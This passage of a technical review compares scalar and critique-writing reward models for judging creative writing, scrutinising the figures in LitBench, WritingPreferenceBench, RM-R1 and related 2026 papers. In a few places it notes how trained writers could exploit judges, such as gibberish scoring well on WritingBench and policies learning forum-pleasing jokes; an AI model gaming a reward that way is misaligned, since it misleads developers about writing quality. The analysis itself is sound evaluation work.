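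Some independent evidence supports the view that reasons for liking a story are hard to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 42 kinds of preference, including upvotes on r/WritingPrompts. It compared models given only scores on written criteria and programmed checks with models that also learned from the text itself. In code, maths, journalism and law, the criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the preference that the models that also used the text could predict. In creative writing, humour and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. Community votes were harder to capture this way than the choices of editors and prize juries.

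A judge that relied only on its written reasons would lose any information they left out. But a critique-first judge can still use the stories when it gives its verdict, so it may lose less than the criteria-based models did. Spangher and colleagues' results make Fein and colleagues' explanation plausible, but LitBench tested only one way of teaching a judge to reason, and probably not the best one.

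### Explanations that discuss the plot

Fein and colleagues also looked for features of the judges' explanations that predicted a correct verdict, using categories inspired by a creative-writing textbook. The best predictor was discussing the plot, which was associated with 14.8% higher correctness across all the models. This link was strongest for Anthropic's models. Most of the other features had little connection with accuracy.

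Longer explanations weren't reliably better either. Gemma 3 12B wrote the longest explanations on average and was right 65.7% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote less than a third as much and was right 71.0% of the time. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of how writing more would affect any one model's accuracy.

The plot result may reflect what the forum's readers reward. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. In one, a tyrant queen wins her opponents over with absurd politeness. Many losing stories felt dry or confusing, and one science-fiction tale had too many characters to follow. The losing stories were not typically ungrammatical or incoherent, so checking for technical errors would rarely have identified the winner.

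However, a judge may discuss the plot mainly when one plot is obviously better, and such pairs are easier to judge anyway. A direct test would be to instruct the same model to discuss the plot in every pair and check whether its accuracy improved. The researchers wrote prompts with different criteria and chose the best one for each model family, but they don't report how each prompt performed.

### Human readers and generated stories

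LitBench's stories are all by people, but a judge used in training has to compare stories by a language model. Fein and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts from the dataset, and ranked the stories with their 8-billion-parameter scalar judge. They showed the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt to 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, 10 to 13 of whom assessed each pair.

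The readers chose the judge's favourite story 56.4% of the time. The *LitBench* preprint (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives slightly different figures, 57% for the favourite and 41% for the other story, and reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

This is a modest result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair to tell apart. Many of the stories compared in a rollout group would be closer in the judge's ranking. With only 40 pairs, the result could also depend heavily on which prompts the team chose.

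The 56.4% isn't directly comparable with the 78% on the test set, though, because it measures agreement with individual readers' choices, while the 78% measures agreement with the combined votes of many readers. If 56% of readers preferred the judge's favourite in every pair, the judge would agree with the majority on all 40 pairs. The same average could also come from strong agreement on some pairs and strong disagreement on others.

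The study used only the scalar judge to rank the stories, so it can't show whether the critique-first judge would have done worse on generated fiction. In Mahan and colleagues' experiments, the critique helped most on unfamiliar material, and generated stories are unfamiliar to a judge trained on stories by people.

### What upvotes measure

The filters reduce some of the distortions in Reddit votes but can't remove them. The Stanford Human Preferences team warns that scores are public and that high scores attract more upvotes. In an online discussion of the dataset, *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, the team cites research that puts this herding effect as high as 25% to 32%. A story that was posted later and still won must have overcome this effect, but early voters still have more influence than later ones.

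They also found that training only on pairs in which the winner had more than twice the loser's score improved accuracy, because noise is less likely to reverse a wide gap. LitBench includes pairs in which the winner has only about a third more votes than the loser. Its 10-vote minimum offers some protection against noise, but in the closest pairs the label still depends on a margin of four votes.

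Fein and colleagues acknowledge that humour, time of posting, an author's reputation and other social factors can affect votes. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, as the preprint points out. In reply to doubts about the labels, the researchers offer an analysis of what the winning stories have in common. It uses a method from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which works in several steps:

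1. An embedding model turns each story into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its content and style.
2. The researchers subtract the loser's numbers from the winner's.
3. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, learns to describe each difference with about 4 features from a list of 32.
4. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words.
5. A simple linear model predicts the winner from the features.

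The linear model was right on 61.2% of pairs it hadn't seen. The table lists some of the features it used most. Features that readers tended to prefer have positive weights.

| Feature of the story | Weight | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Main character's thoughts and emotional self-reflection | +0.178 | 27% |
| Storytelling that refers to itself | +0.157 | 11% |
| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour | +0.139 | 12% |
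| Warm family relationships | +0.107 | 26% |
| Extended world-building | −0.084 | 11% |
| First-person narration focused on the narrator | −0.288 | 27% |

A creative-writing teacher might discuss several of these features, which supports the claim that upvotes reflect more than popularity. But the largest weight counts against first-person narration, which plenty of good fiction uses, so that preference looks more like one forum's taste than a measure of quality. Movva and colleagues also caution that such features correlate with people's choices but don't necessarily cause them.

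The features account for only part of what the trained judges learned. The linear model beats random guessing by 11.2 points, while the scalar judge beats it by about 28, so roughly 60% of the scalar judge's advantage remains unexplained. The analysis can't rule out the social influences, because it covers only the text of the stories. An author's reputation could have decided many votes without appearing among the 32 features.

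Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users in the Stanford Human Preferences data favoured jokes and informal language, which annotators in two other datasets disliked. Most of those Reddit posts were requests for advice or explanations, but Fein and colleagues noticed something similar in LitBench's winning stories. A policy trained on LitBench's preferences might learn to end a serious story with a joke.

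The paper's appendix contains the clearest evidence that upvotes are a narrow measure. Fein and colleagues tested their best judge on five public sets of writing comparisons, which another group had compiled largely from edited drafts and model-generated text. Its accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 66.8% across the sets and was 52% over all 4,736 comparisons, barely better than guessing. These sets differ from LitBench in both the writing and the people who judged it, so either could explain the drop. Because a policy's stories are also model-generated, these results are probably a better guide to the judge's reliability in training than its 78% accuracy on Reddit stories.

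## WritingPreferenceBench: scalar and generative judges on matched pairs

A few months after Fein and colleagues first reported that written reasoning lowered a judge's accuracy on stories, another benchmark gave the opposite result. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li et al., 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, which researchers at ByteDance and the open-source community M-A-P first released in October 2025. It contains 1,800 pairs of answers by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. In the headline results, scalar reward models picked the answer people preferred 52.7% of the time, language models without judge training 53.9%, and generative reward models that reason first 81.8%.

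The last figure is one model's score in English, while the scalar figure is an average over models and languages. The same average for the generative judges is about 65%, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12. The best generative judge also scored much lower in a later test.

### How the pairs were made

Two creative-writing instructors drafted short outlines for 51 kinds of writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests, which the instructors revised until both approved them. One request is for a modern poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator, which no longer cools and is now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, wrote five answers to each request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request.

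Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining answers after eight hours of training. A score of 3 meant creative and fit for publication, 2 competent but predictable, 1 formulaic, and 0 fundamentally flawed or off-topic. Ying and colleagues accepted a pair only if it met three conditions:

1. At least two of three annotators agreed on which answer was better.
2. The scores differed by at least 1 point.
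3. The pair had no confounding factor, such as a large difference in length.

These labels avoid the effects of timing and popularity that complicate Reddit votes, and models wrote the answers, as in policy training. But the one-point rule removes pairs of similar quality, which are common in a rollout group. In English, the preferred answers scored 2.91 on average and the rejected ones 1.60.

### What the screening missed

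Ying and colleagues' own word counts show that the paired answers are not matched for length, although the paper describes them as matched for both correctness and length, so that only subjective quality separates them.

| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, preferred | 1,450 | 1,802 | 962 |
| English, rejected | 840 | 593 | 792 |
| Chinese, preferred | 1,874 | 1,968 | 1,341 |
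| Chinese, rejected | 1,458 | 1,311 | 1,219 |

The preferred English answer is on average about 610 words longer than the rejected one in its pair, so the pairs aren't matched on length. The medians are much closer, which suggests that a minority of very long answers accounts for most of the gap. Ying and colleagues may be right that the wide spread in lengths is a mark of creativity, on the theory that formulaic writing settles into a standard length and original writing doesn't. But they don't report how often the longer answer was preferred, so we can't tell how well a judge would do by always picking the longer answer.

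Some pairs also still differ in basic quality, so a judge could get them right without any literary taste. Under the annotators' guide, answers with awkward wording score 1, as do some in the wrong language. Annotators are also asked to consider whether an answer meets the request's explicit constraints. In Chinese, the rejected answers have a mean score of 1.115 and a standard deviation of 0.567. If every score is a whole number, about 11% of these answers must have scored 0, the grade for unusable answers. The same calculation gives about 3% in English.

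### How RM-R1 judges

All three generative reward models in the test belong to RM-R1, a family of pairwise, critique-first judges. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, wrote a prompt that makes the judge sort each request into one of two types. If the request involves maths, code or other reasoning, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. Otherwise it treats the request as chat, which would normally include a request for a story, and takes these steps:

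1. Write a rubric, or list of criteria, for this request.
2. Give each criterion a weight and justify the choice.
3. Compare the answers on the criteria, quoting or summarizing them.
4. Name the better answer.

Like Writing-Zero's judge, RM-R1 writes its own criteria, but it outputs only a winner, without scores. When it compared two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%.

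The judge was first fine-tuned on example judgements of about 8,700 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these judgements, but roughly a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat requests. OpenAI's o3 was given the correct verdicts and rewrote the faulty judgements. The judge was then trained with GRPO on about 64,000 more pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

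None of RM-R1's seven training sets is devoted to creative writing, though the general chat sets may include some. About two thirds of the 72,000 or so pairs cover maths, code or other reasoning, and the rest cover chat and safety. One set of 8,504 chat pairs targets length bias.

Only the version built on Qwen 2.5 went through both stages. The two versions built on DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models were trained without the examples and used a shorter prompt that left out the rubric steps. WritingPreferenceBench therefore tests one judge explicitly trained to write rubrics and two that reason more freely.

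Chen, Li and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps on general benchmarks. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on all the training data to output only a verdict, and it averaged 77.4% on three tests. RM-R1, built from the same model, averaged 81.2%. Most of the difference came from RMB, where the fine-tuned model scored 65.9% and RM-R1 scored 73.0%. Their RewardBench scores were nearly equal. This suggests that reasoning helps, but RM-R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, which could explain some of the difference.

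### Where the 81.8% comes from

The table gives the accuracy of all seven reward models on WritingPreferenceBench. The last column and the two average rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | English | Chinese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath 7B (scalar) | 46.8 | 53.5 | 50.2 |
| RM-Mistral 7B (scalar) | 62.6 | 55.6 | 59.1 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B (scalar) | 53.1 | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| Skywork-Gemma 27B (scalar) | 46.8 | 51.2 | 49.0 |
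| **Scalar average** | 52.3 | 53.1 | 52.7 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek 7B | 56.8 | 50.3 | 53.6 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek 14B | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.8 | 73.3 | 77.6 |
| **Generative average** | 67.0 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

The headline compares four scalar models, averaged over two languages, with the best generative model in its better language. WritingPreferenceBench's project page repeats the comparison, although a table on the same page lists 81.8% as that model's English score.

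Even the 12-point gap depends heavily on one model. Without the Qwen version of RM-R1, the generative average is 58.1%, slightly below RM-Mistral's 59.1%. The Qwen version's lead is also surprising. It averaged 73.9% on the three general tests, below the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek version (79.6%) and Skywork-Llama (77.5%), yet it beat them on writing by 15 and 25 points.

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning, but their results for models without judge training don't fit that conclusion well. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no reasoning mode, scored 68.7% in English, while Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored 61.0% and o3 scored 48.1%. Across the 14 models, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. However, all of the models had to justify their choices, so none gave only a verdict.

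### Guessing, and two nearly identical rows

Ying and colleagues call the scalar models' accuracy statistically indistinguishable from chance, which is wrong for RM-Mistral. Guessing on the 1,200 English pairs would rarely give an accuracy more than 3 percentage points from 50%, and RM-Mistral scored 62.6%. Its 55.6% on the 600 Chinese pairs is also higher than guessing would normally produce.

The two English scores of 46.8% are slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so a judge with that score would tend to prefer the answers that people rejected. An average of 52.7% can therefore obscure the difference between one judge that has learned something useful and others that tend to prefer the rejected answers.

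Those two scores are suspicious in any case. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have the same average, standard deviation, and English accuracy in seven of eight genres. They differ only on functional documents, where AceMath has 48.0% and Skywork-Gemma 49.0%. Models of such different sizes, from different developers, are very unlikely to agree this closely, so someone probably copied one row over the other by mistake. The averages support this, because a 1-point difference on the 240 or so functional documents should change the overall average by 0.2 points, yet both averages are 46.8%.

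AceMath is also a poor baseline because NVIDIA built it to assess mathematical solutions. Leaving it out raises the scalar average by only 0.9 points, to 53.6%. Leaving out Skywork-Gemma as well raises the average to 55.8% and reduces the gap to 9 points.

The best judge's results are also inconsistent. In their discussion, Ying and colleagues give 64.5% as the best Chinese score for a generative judge, but their table has 73.3%. They later cite 62.5% as the accuracy of the best bilingual reward model. The table also lists 85.9% for the Qwen version on English scripts, which no whole number of correct verdicts on 23 pairs can produce. That cell has little effect on the average, but the conflicting figures make the row less trustworthy.

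### Eleven poems

The genres vary greatly in size. The number of pairs in each genre is calculated from the accuracy figures for the models without judge training. For example, English script scores of 21.7%, 34.8% and 43.5% correspond to 5, 8 and 10 correct verdicts out of 23.

| Genre | English pairs | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 242 | 107 |
| Promotional writing | 227 | 118 |
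| Non-fiction | 128 | 59 |
| Fiction | 321 | 172 |
| Funny writing | 205 | 109 |
| Poetry | 25 | 11 |
| Scripts | 23 | 11 |
| Role-play | 29 | 13 |

About 39% of the pairs are in the first two genres, which include meeting minutes, product manuals and marketing emails, so the benchmark covers a broader range of writing than its description as creative writing suggests. The percentages for the reward models imply slightly different counts in several of the larger genres, so the researchers apparently classified some pairs differently in the two tables.

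Ying and colleagues claim that each of the 51 categories has at least 20 pairs in each language. That would require at least 1,020 Chinese pairs, but the benchmark has only 600. They also claim to have oversampled poetry and scripts, which each make up about 2% of the benchmark.

Some genres have very few pairs, which weakens the evidence for one of the paper's main findings, that judges are unstable across genres. AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which the paper calls a catastrophic failure, is 2 correct verdicts out of 11. If a judge were equally good at every genre, chance alone would give its eight Chinese scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the actual average for the seven reward models is 10.5. The Chinese results are therefore weak evidence of instability, though some English scores vary more than chance would explain.

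In Chinese, the larger RM-R1 model had a higher standard deviation than the smaller one (13.2 versus 9.8). The paper also reports that the larger model is more stable, with the standard deviation falling from 9.8 to 5.5, but this compares the smaller model's result in Chinese with the larger model's in English.

### A second test of the best judge

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested the Qwen version of RM-R1 on WritingPreferenceBench in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The model scored 59.8%, far below the original 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The mix of languages can't explain the gap, because any average of the two original scores would be at least 73.3%.

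Xu and colleagues were testing a rival judge, Rubric-ARM, so they had little reason to get the best out of RM-R1. Differences in prompts, answer order or the handling of long texts could also have contributed to the gap. RM-R1 was trained on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, and many pairs in the benchmark are longer. The gap is still large enough to make the 81.8% a poor basis for choosing a type of judge.

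The table shows how the difference between generative and scalar judges changes with these corrections. Every row except the headline averages over both languages. The rows with the new score use 59.8% for both languages, and they are rough because Xu and colleagues didn't retest the scalar models.

| Comparison | Generative | Scalar | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 81.8 | 52.7 | 29 |
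| All seven reward models | 64.6 | 52.7 | 12 |
| Without AceMath and Skywork-Gemma | 64.6 | 55.8 | 9 |
| All seven, with the new RM-R1 score | 58.6 | 52.7 | 6 |
| Both changes | 58.6 | 55.8 | 3 |

Rubric-ARM scored 63.2%. It consists of two 8-billion-parameter models, one that writes criteria from the request alone and one that uses them to judge the answers. Reinforcement learning alternates between the two models, rewarding each when the verdict matches the preference label in the training data. Rubric-RM, an earlier system with the same two parts but no reinforcement learning, scored 60.3%.

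Xu and colleagues also used both systems to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the creative tasks in WildBench, the model scored 50.1 before training, 57.0 after training with Rubric-RM and 57.3 after training with Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM's 3-point advantage in accuracy made almost no difference to the trained model's score.

The two types of judge rank in the opposite order on another benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models generalize across different preferences. On its writing tasks, a scalar model from the Skywork series scored 67.7% and a generative verifier scored 62.4%. The generative judge did better on reasoning than on writing, while the scalar model did slightly better on writing. *RMGAP* suggests that long answers may distract generative judges from style, but this is a guess.

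### Newer judges, with the answers in both orders

The order of the answers can affect RM-R1 and the models without judge training, but Ying and colleagues don't report whether they randomized it. Their rule for reward models is to compare two scores, so it's unclear from the rule how they handled RM-R1, which gives a single verdict.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, which includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to language models without judge training and averaged the results. They also counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, and so chose a different answer each time. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives accuracy on the pairs where the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

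| Judge | Accuracy | Same position both times | Accuracy when consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B without thinking | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.7% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

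Newer models are apparently not much better at this task. The best score here is below the 68.7% that Doubao-1.5-Pro reached on the full English set, though with 263 pairs chance can shift a result by about 6 points. The test also didn't include any Claude or Gemini models.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Kimi-K2.6 changed its verdict least often, but it was right on only 57% of the pairs where it was consistent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was consistent on only about 100 pairs and right on 72% of those. A developer could use a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Flash in training by asking it twice about each pair and ignoring contradictory verdicts, though this would discard most comparisons.

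DeepSeek-V4-Flash also shows how much an undocumented answer order can affect a score. If it chose the first answer whenever position decided its verdict, it would score about 89% on a test that always showed the preferred answer first and about 27% on one that always showed it second. We don't know whether an order effect like this influenced RM-R1's 81.8%, but it could explain both unusually high scores and scores well below chance, such as o3's 42.0% in Chinese.

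Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode, which comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than comparing different models. Thinking raised accuracy from 61.6% to 63.9%, or 12 more correct verdicts out of 526, too few to rule out chance. Across all the tasks in LongJudgeBench, including research reports and medical reviews, thinking lowered this model's average accuracy.

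Giving the judges written criteria helped even less. GPT-5.2 improved from 52.7% to 57.2%, but the other scores stayed the same or fell slightly.

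## Judges built for stories and open-ended writing in 2026

LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench tested judges on fixed pairs, but neither used its judges' verdicts to train a writing model. Several later projects built judges for stories and other open-ended writing and used them either to train a writing model or to pick the best of its drafts. In one project, human readers preferred the model trained with a critique-first judge to one trained with a scalar judge, and the rest of the training was apparently the same. The other projects provide weaker evidence about which type of judge is better, because they either changed several things at once or made no such comparison.

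### Learning from screenwriters' choices

*Rewarding Creativity* describes a judge that another team at Alibaba built for story continuations. The judge reads the character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of the next part and two continuations. It analyses both for qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional effect, then picks the better one.

Professional screenwriters picked the better continuation in over 4,000 pairs, without giving reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged every pair in both orders to supply the reasons. It was instructed to identify what the scene had to achieve dramatically and to base criteria on that. The prompt also listed general criteria such as consistent characters and good pacing, which suit fiction better than the usefulness and harmlessness in Writing-Zero's template.

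The team kept Gemini's reasoning only when its verdict matched the screenwriter's in both presentation orders. About 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third. Random guessing would have passed a quarter. The team then trained the judge on these examples with supervised fine-tuning.

It then trained with GRPO on hard pairs, which Gemini had failed, and easy synthetic pairs, on which several language models agreed in both orders. Jia and colleagues had kept only pairs with a clear winner, and their judge soon ran out of pairs it could learn from.

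A correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, but the team adjusts these rewards for the judge's confidence, measured by entropy. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Critiques with entropy above the batch median count as uncertain.

| Verdict | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.0 |

The weights focus training on wrong verdicts reached confidently and right ones reached uncertainly. They can also penalize critiques that are both confident and right. Suppose all eight critiques of a pair reach the right verdict, four confidently and four uncertainly. The average reward is 1.0, so the uncertain critiques get an advantage of +0.5 and the confident ones −0.5. The update makes the confident critiques less probable, whereas ordinary GRPO would make no change. This may partly explain why the largest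 judge's entropy rose steadily during training, which the paper interprets as healthy exploration.

The team tested the judges on another 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for judges built from three sizes of Qwen 2.5.

| Size | Scalar judge | Generative judge, fine-tuned | Generative judge after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.8 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
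| 14B | 53.2 | 61.8 | 66.7 |
| 32B | 54.1 | 63.1 | 68.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0%. The best generative judge beat the best scalar judge by 14 points, far more than chance would produce. But the scalar judge is a weak baseline, since its 54.1% on 500 pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. LitBench's much smaller scalar judge did far better on Reddit stories, so scalar judges can work for fiction.

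The two judges may also have been trained on different labels. According to the paper's appendix, language models supplied the preference data for both judges, and the human judgements were used to fine-tune the generative judge. If the scalar judge was never trained on screenwriters' choices, testing it on those choices put it at a disadvantage.

The 32-billion-parameter judge's average training reward reached about 1.0, the highest possible average, while the smaller judges levelled off between 0.3 and 0.5. By then it was apparently right on nearly every training pair, but it beat the 14-billion-parameter judge by only 1.6 points on the test. Either it had memorised much of its training data or the synthetic pairs were too easy.

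### The same training with a different judge

*Rewarding Creativity* starts with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model further trained on about 30 billion tokens of story text. It fine-tunes this model on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trains it on the judge's verdicts, with a random reference from each rollout group, as in BRPO. Human annotators compared the resulting model's stories with those of three other models on 300 new prompts.

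| Compared with | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A model trained with GRPO on the scalar judge | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

In the second row, as in Writing-Zero's comparison, both the judge and the training method differ. To isolate the judge's effect, the team trained another writer with its own method and the scalar judge. Annotators preferred the writer trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time. If this comparison also covered 300 prompts, the generative judge's writer had 188 wins and at most 112 losses, a split that would very rarely occur by chance.

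This experiment, which Jia and colleagues did not run, is good evidence that the choice of judge affected the stories. It doesn't show that a judge that writes critiques is better than a good scalar model, because the scalar model used here was hardly better than chance. The paper reporting it also doesn't explain how scalar scores became rewards in that run, or whether the annotators were screenwriters.

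The paper does not report the length of the stories. It cites a drop in response length, from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,500, as evidence that the models learned to avoid verbosity, but those figures come from the judge's training and so measure the length of its critiques.

### Criteria without a critique

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging between two models. A critic reads only the request and writes five criteria, each with a description of what poor, average and excellent answers look like. For a wedding blessing for a friend's daughter, the criteria were emotional resonance, originality, concision, cultural fit and beauty of language. The judge then reads the request, the criteria and two answers, and outputs only "A" or "B".

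The judge is instructed to compare the answers on every criterion but not to write the comparison down. This makes it a verdict-only judge with written criteria, although Wei and colleagues present generative reasoning as one of its advantages over scalar models. Writing the criteria before seeing any answers may reduce accuracy, as it did in *Open Rubric System*, but it means the same criteria can be used for a whole rollout group.

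The researchers trained the judge by supervised fine-tuning alone, on about 43,000 LitBench pairs and 6,000 pairs of Chinese greetings. During training, they swapped the order of the answers half the time to reduce position bias. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the labels.

| Base model | LitBench, before training | LitBench, after | Greetings, before | Greetings, after |
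|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.7 | 72.8 | 64.3 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.3 | 77.6 | 84.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6 | 79.6 | 93.8 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8 | 80.7 | 94.4 | 99.4 |

The greetings are too easy to show differences between the trained judges. On LitBench, Wei and colleagues compare their 80.7% with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 78% for the best scalar models. They describe all three figures as results on the same benchmark, but the details are inconsistent.

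In the caption of their results table, Wei and colleagues describe the scores as agreement with proprietary judges, and their appendix gives GPT-4o as an example. Yet the scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 are identical to those Fein and colleagues published for agreement with Reddit votes. The 78% has no row in the table but matches the result Fein and colleagues reported for their scalar judge. Wei and colleagues probably took these numbers from LitBench and ran only their own judge.

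If so, the three figures come from the same test set but not the same protocol. Fein and colleagues showed untrained models each pair in both orders, while Wei and colleagues don't say how they ordered the answers in testing. If the caption is right, the 80.7% measures agreement with another language model, and comparing it with the other two figures would be meaningless. The caption is more likely wrong, because a judge trained on Reddit votes has no obvious reason to agree that closely with GPT-4o.

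Even on the favourable reading, the lead over the scalar judge is under 3 points, and the two judges use different base models. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right on 68.8% of pairs, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model the same size as the one used for LitBench's scalar judge. Wei and colleagues do not report results for a judge trained on the same pairs without criteria, so the better base model could explain the whole lead. Their result is consistent with LitBench's finding that a judge can predict upvotes well without writing a critique.

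### Penalties that outweigh the verdict

Wei and colleagues used the judge to train Qwen3 writers of three sizes, with six answers per request. Unlike in BRPO, each answer meets its own randomly chosen opponent from the group. A win earns +2 and a loss −2. Two penalties are then subtracted, and GRPO turns the totals into advantages:

- 5 points for using the wrong mode. Long pieces must begin with a plan, and short ones must not contain one.
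- Up to 5 points for length, if a long piece is too short or a short piece is too long.

A winning poem that starts with a plan scores 2 − 5 = −3, while a losing poem without a plan scores −2, so winning can't make up for using the wrong mode. The length penalty also limits padding in short pieces, even if the judge is biased toward longer writing.

After training, the 8-billion-parameter writer chose the right mode for 91.4% of test requests, up from 74.5%. The reward trains this choice directly, and the writer's prompt also includes instructions on when to plan, though Wei and colleagues call the ability emergent. The smallest writer got worse at choosing the mode, falling from 64.7% to 56.8%.

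On WritingBench, the largest writer model's overall score rose from 77.1 to 82.4 out of 100, and its literature and art score rose from 73.7 to 80.8. A language model trained as a critic gave these scores, on the same benchmark where Jia and colleagues' gibberish had scored so well. The results table lists the untrained 8-billion-parameter model twice, at 75.6 and 77.1, so a change of setup alone can apparently move the score by 1.5 points, which is less than the overall gain of 5.3 points.

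For short greetings, the share rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%, just above Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Wei and colleagues say the ratings came from an "adversarial framework" but do not identify the rater. They report no human evaluation of the writing, no writing model trained with a scalar judge, and no run without the penalties. The penalties may account for much of the improvement in greetings, since a model that plans at length before writing a one-line blessing easily spoils it.

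### Human stories that judges rank too low

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *StoryAlign* that general-purpose reward models are poor at choosing stories. The Tsinghua University researchers gave judges a premise and four stories and asked for the best one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test has 1,133 sets of stories, in two groups.

In 624 sets, language models wrote all four stories. Four other language models scored them, and human annotators checked the combined ranking, or ranked the stories themselves where the models disagreed strongly. In the other 509 sets, one story came from a person on r/WritingPrompts and is always the correct choice. The researchers assumed it was the best, asked annotators to confirm this, and dropped 91 sets where the annotators were unsure.

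| Judge | Type | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| QRM (Llama, 8B) | Scalar | 14.9% |
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma, 27B) | Scalar | 32.7% |
| ArmoRM (Llama, 8B) | Scalar | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative, no judge training | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Generative, no judge training | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative, no judge training | 56.8% |
| Grok 3 | Generative, no judge training | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o | Generative, no judge training | 66.3% |
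| StoryReward (Llama, 8B) | Scores each story, trained on stories | 61.4% |
| StoryReward (Qwen, 8B) | Scores each story, trained on stories | 75.0% |

Among the general-purpose judges, the stronger generative models beat every scalar one. But StoryReward, Xia and colleagues' own model, did best overall, and it gives each story a score as a scalar judge does. Its training on stories seems to matter more than its type. The researchers didn't train a generative judge on the same pairs, so it's unclear whether adding a critique would have raised or lowered the score.

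QRM's 14.9% is well below guessing, so it must systematically favour the wrong stories. Existing judges did much worse on the sets with a human story, because they tended to pick generated ones. Xia and colleagues report that one scoring method based on a language model picked the right story in 94% of the sets without a human story and 54% of the sets with one. The 94% may overstate the method's accuracy, because language models also helped to produce the labels for those sets.

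This weakness has a limited effect on training, because a rollout group contains no human stories. StoryReward, by contrast, does well when a human story is present but is less reliable at picking the best of several similar generated stories, which a judge has to do in training.

StoryReward learned from about 94,000 pairs, nearly half of which involved human writing:

- About 6,000 pairs of human stories from the Chinese site Douban, with the more widely read one as the winner.
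- About 30,000 human stories paired with a language model's rewrite, with the human version as the winner.
- About 10,000 pairs of generated stories in which only the winner's author, a language model, had seen a person's version.

In the remaining pairs, language models wrote both stories, and the label came from another model or from the assumption that a larger model writes better.

The third method replaced a simpler one, in which Xia and colleagues used the human text itself as the winner. The resulting judge was right less than 30% of the time. They suspect it had learned to detect superficial signs of human authorship instead of quality.

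The rewrites carry a similar risk. Some prompts ask for a different ending or tone, which could well damage a story. Others ask for more poetic language or richer inner conflict, yet the rewrite is still labeled worse. The researchers checked only 20 samples to test the assumption that the human version is better. Even so, these pairs were useful, since replacing them with other generated pairs lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 69.9%.

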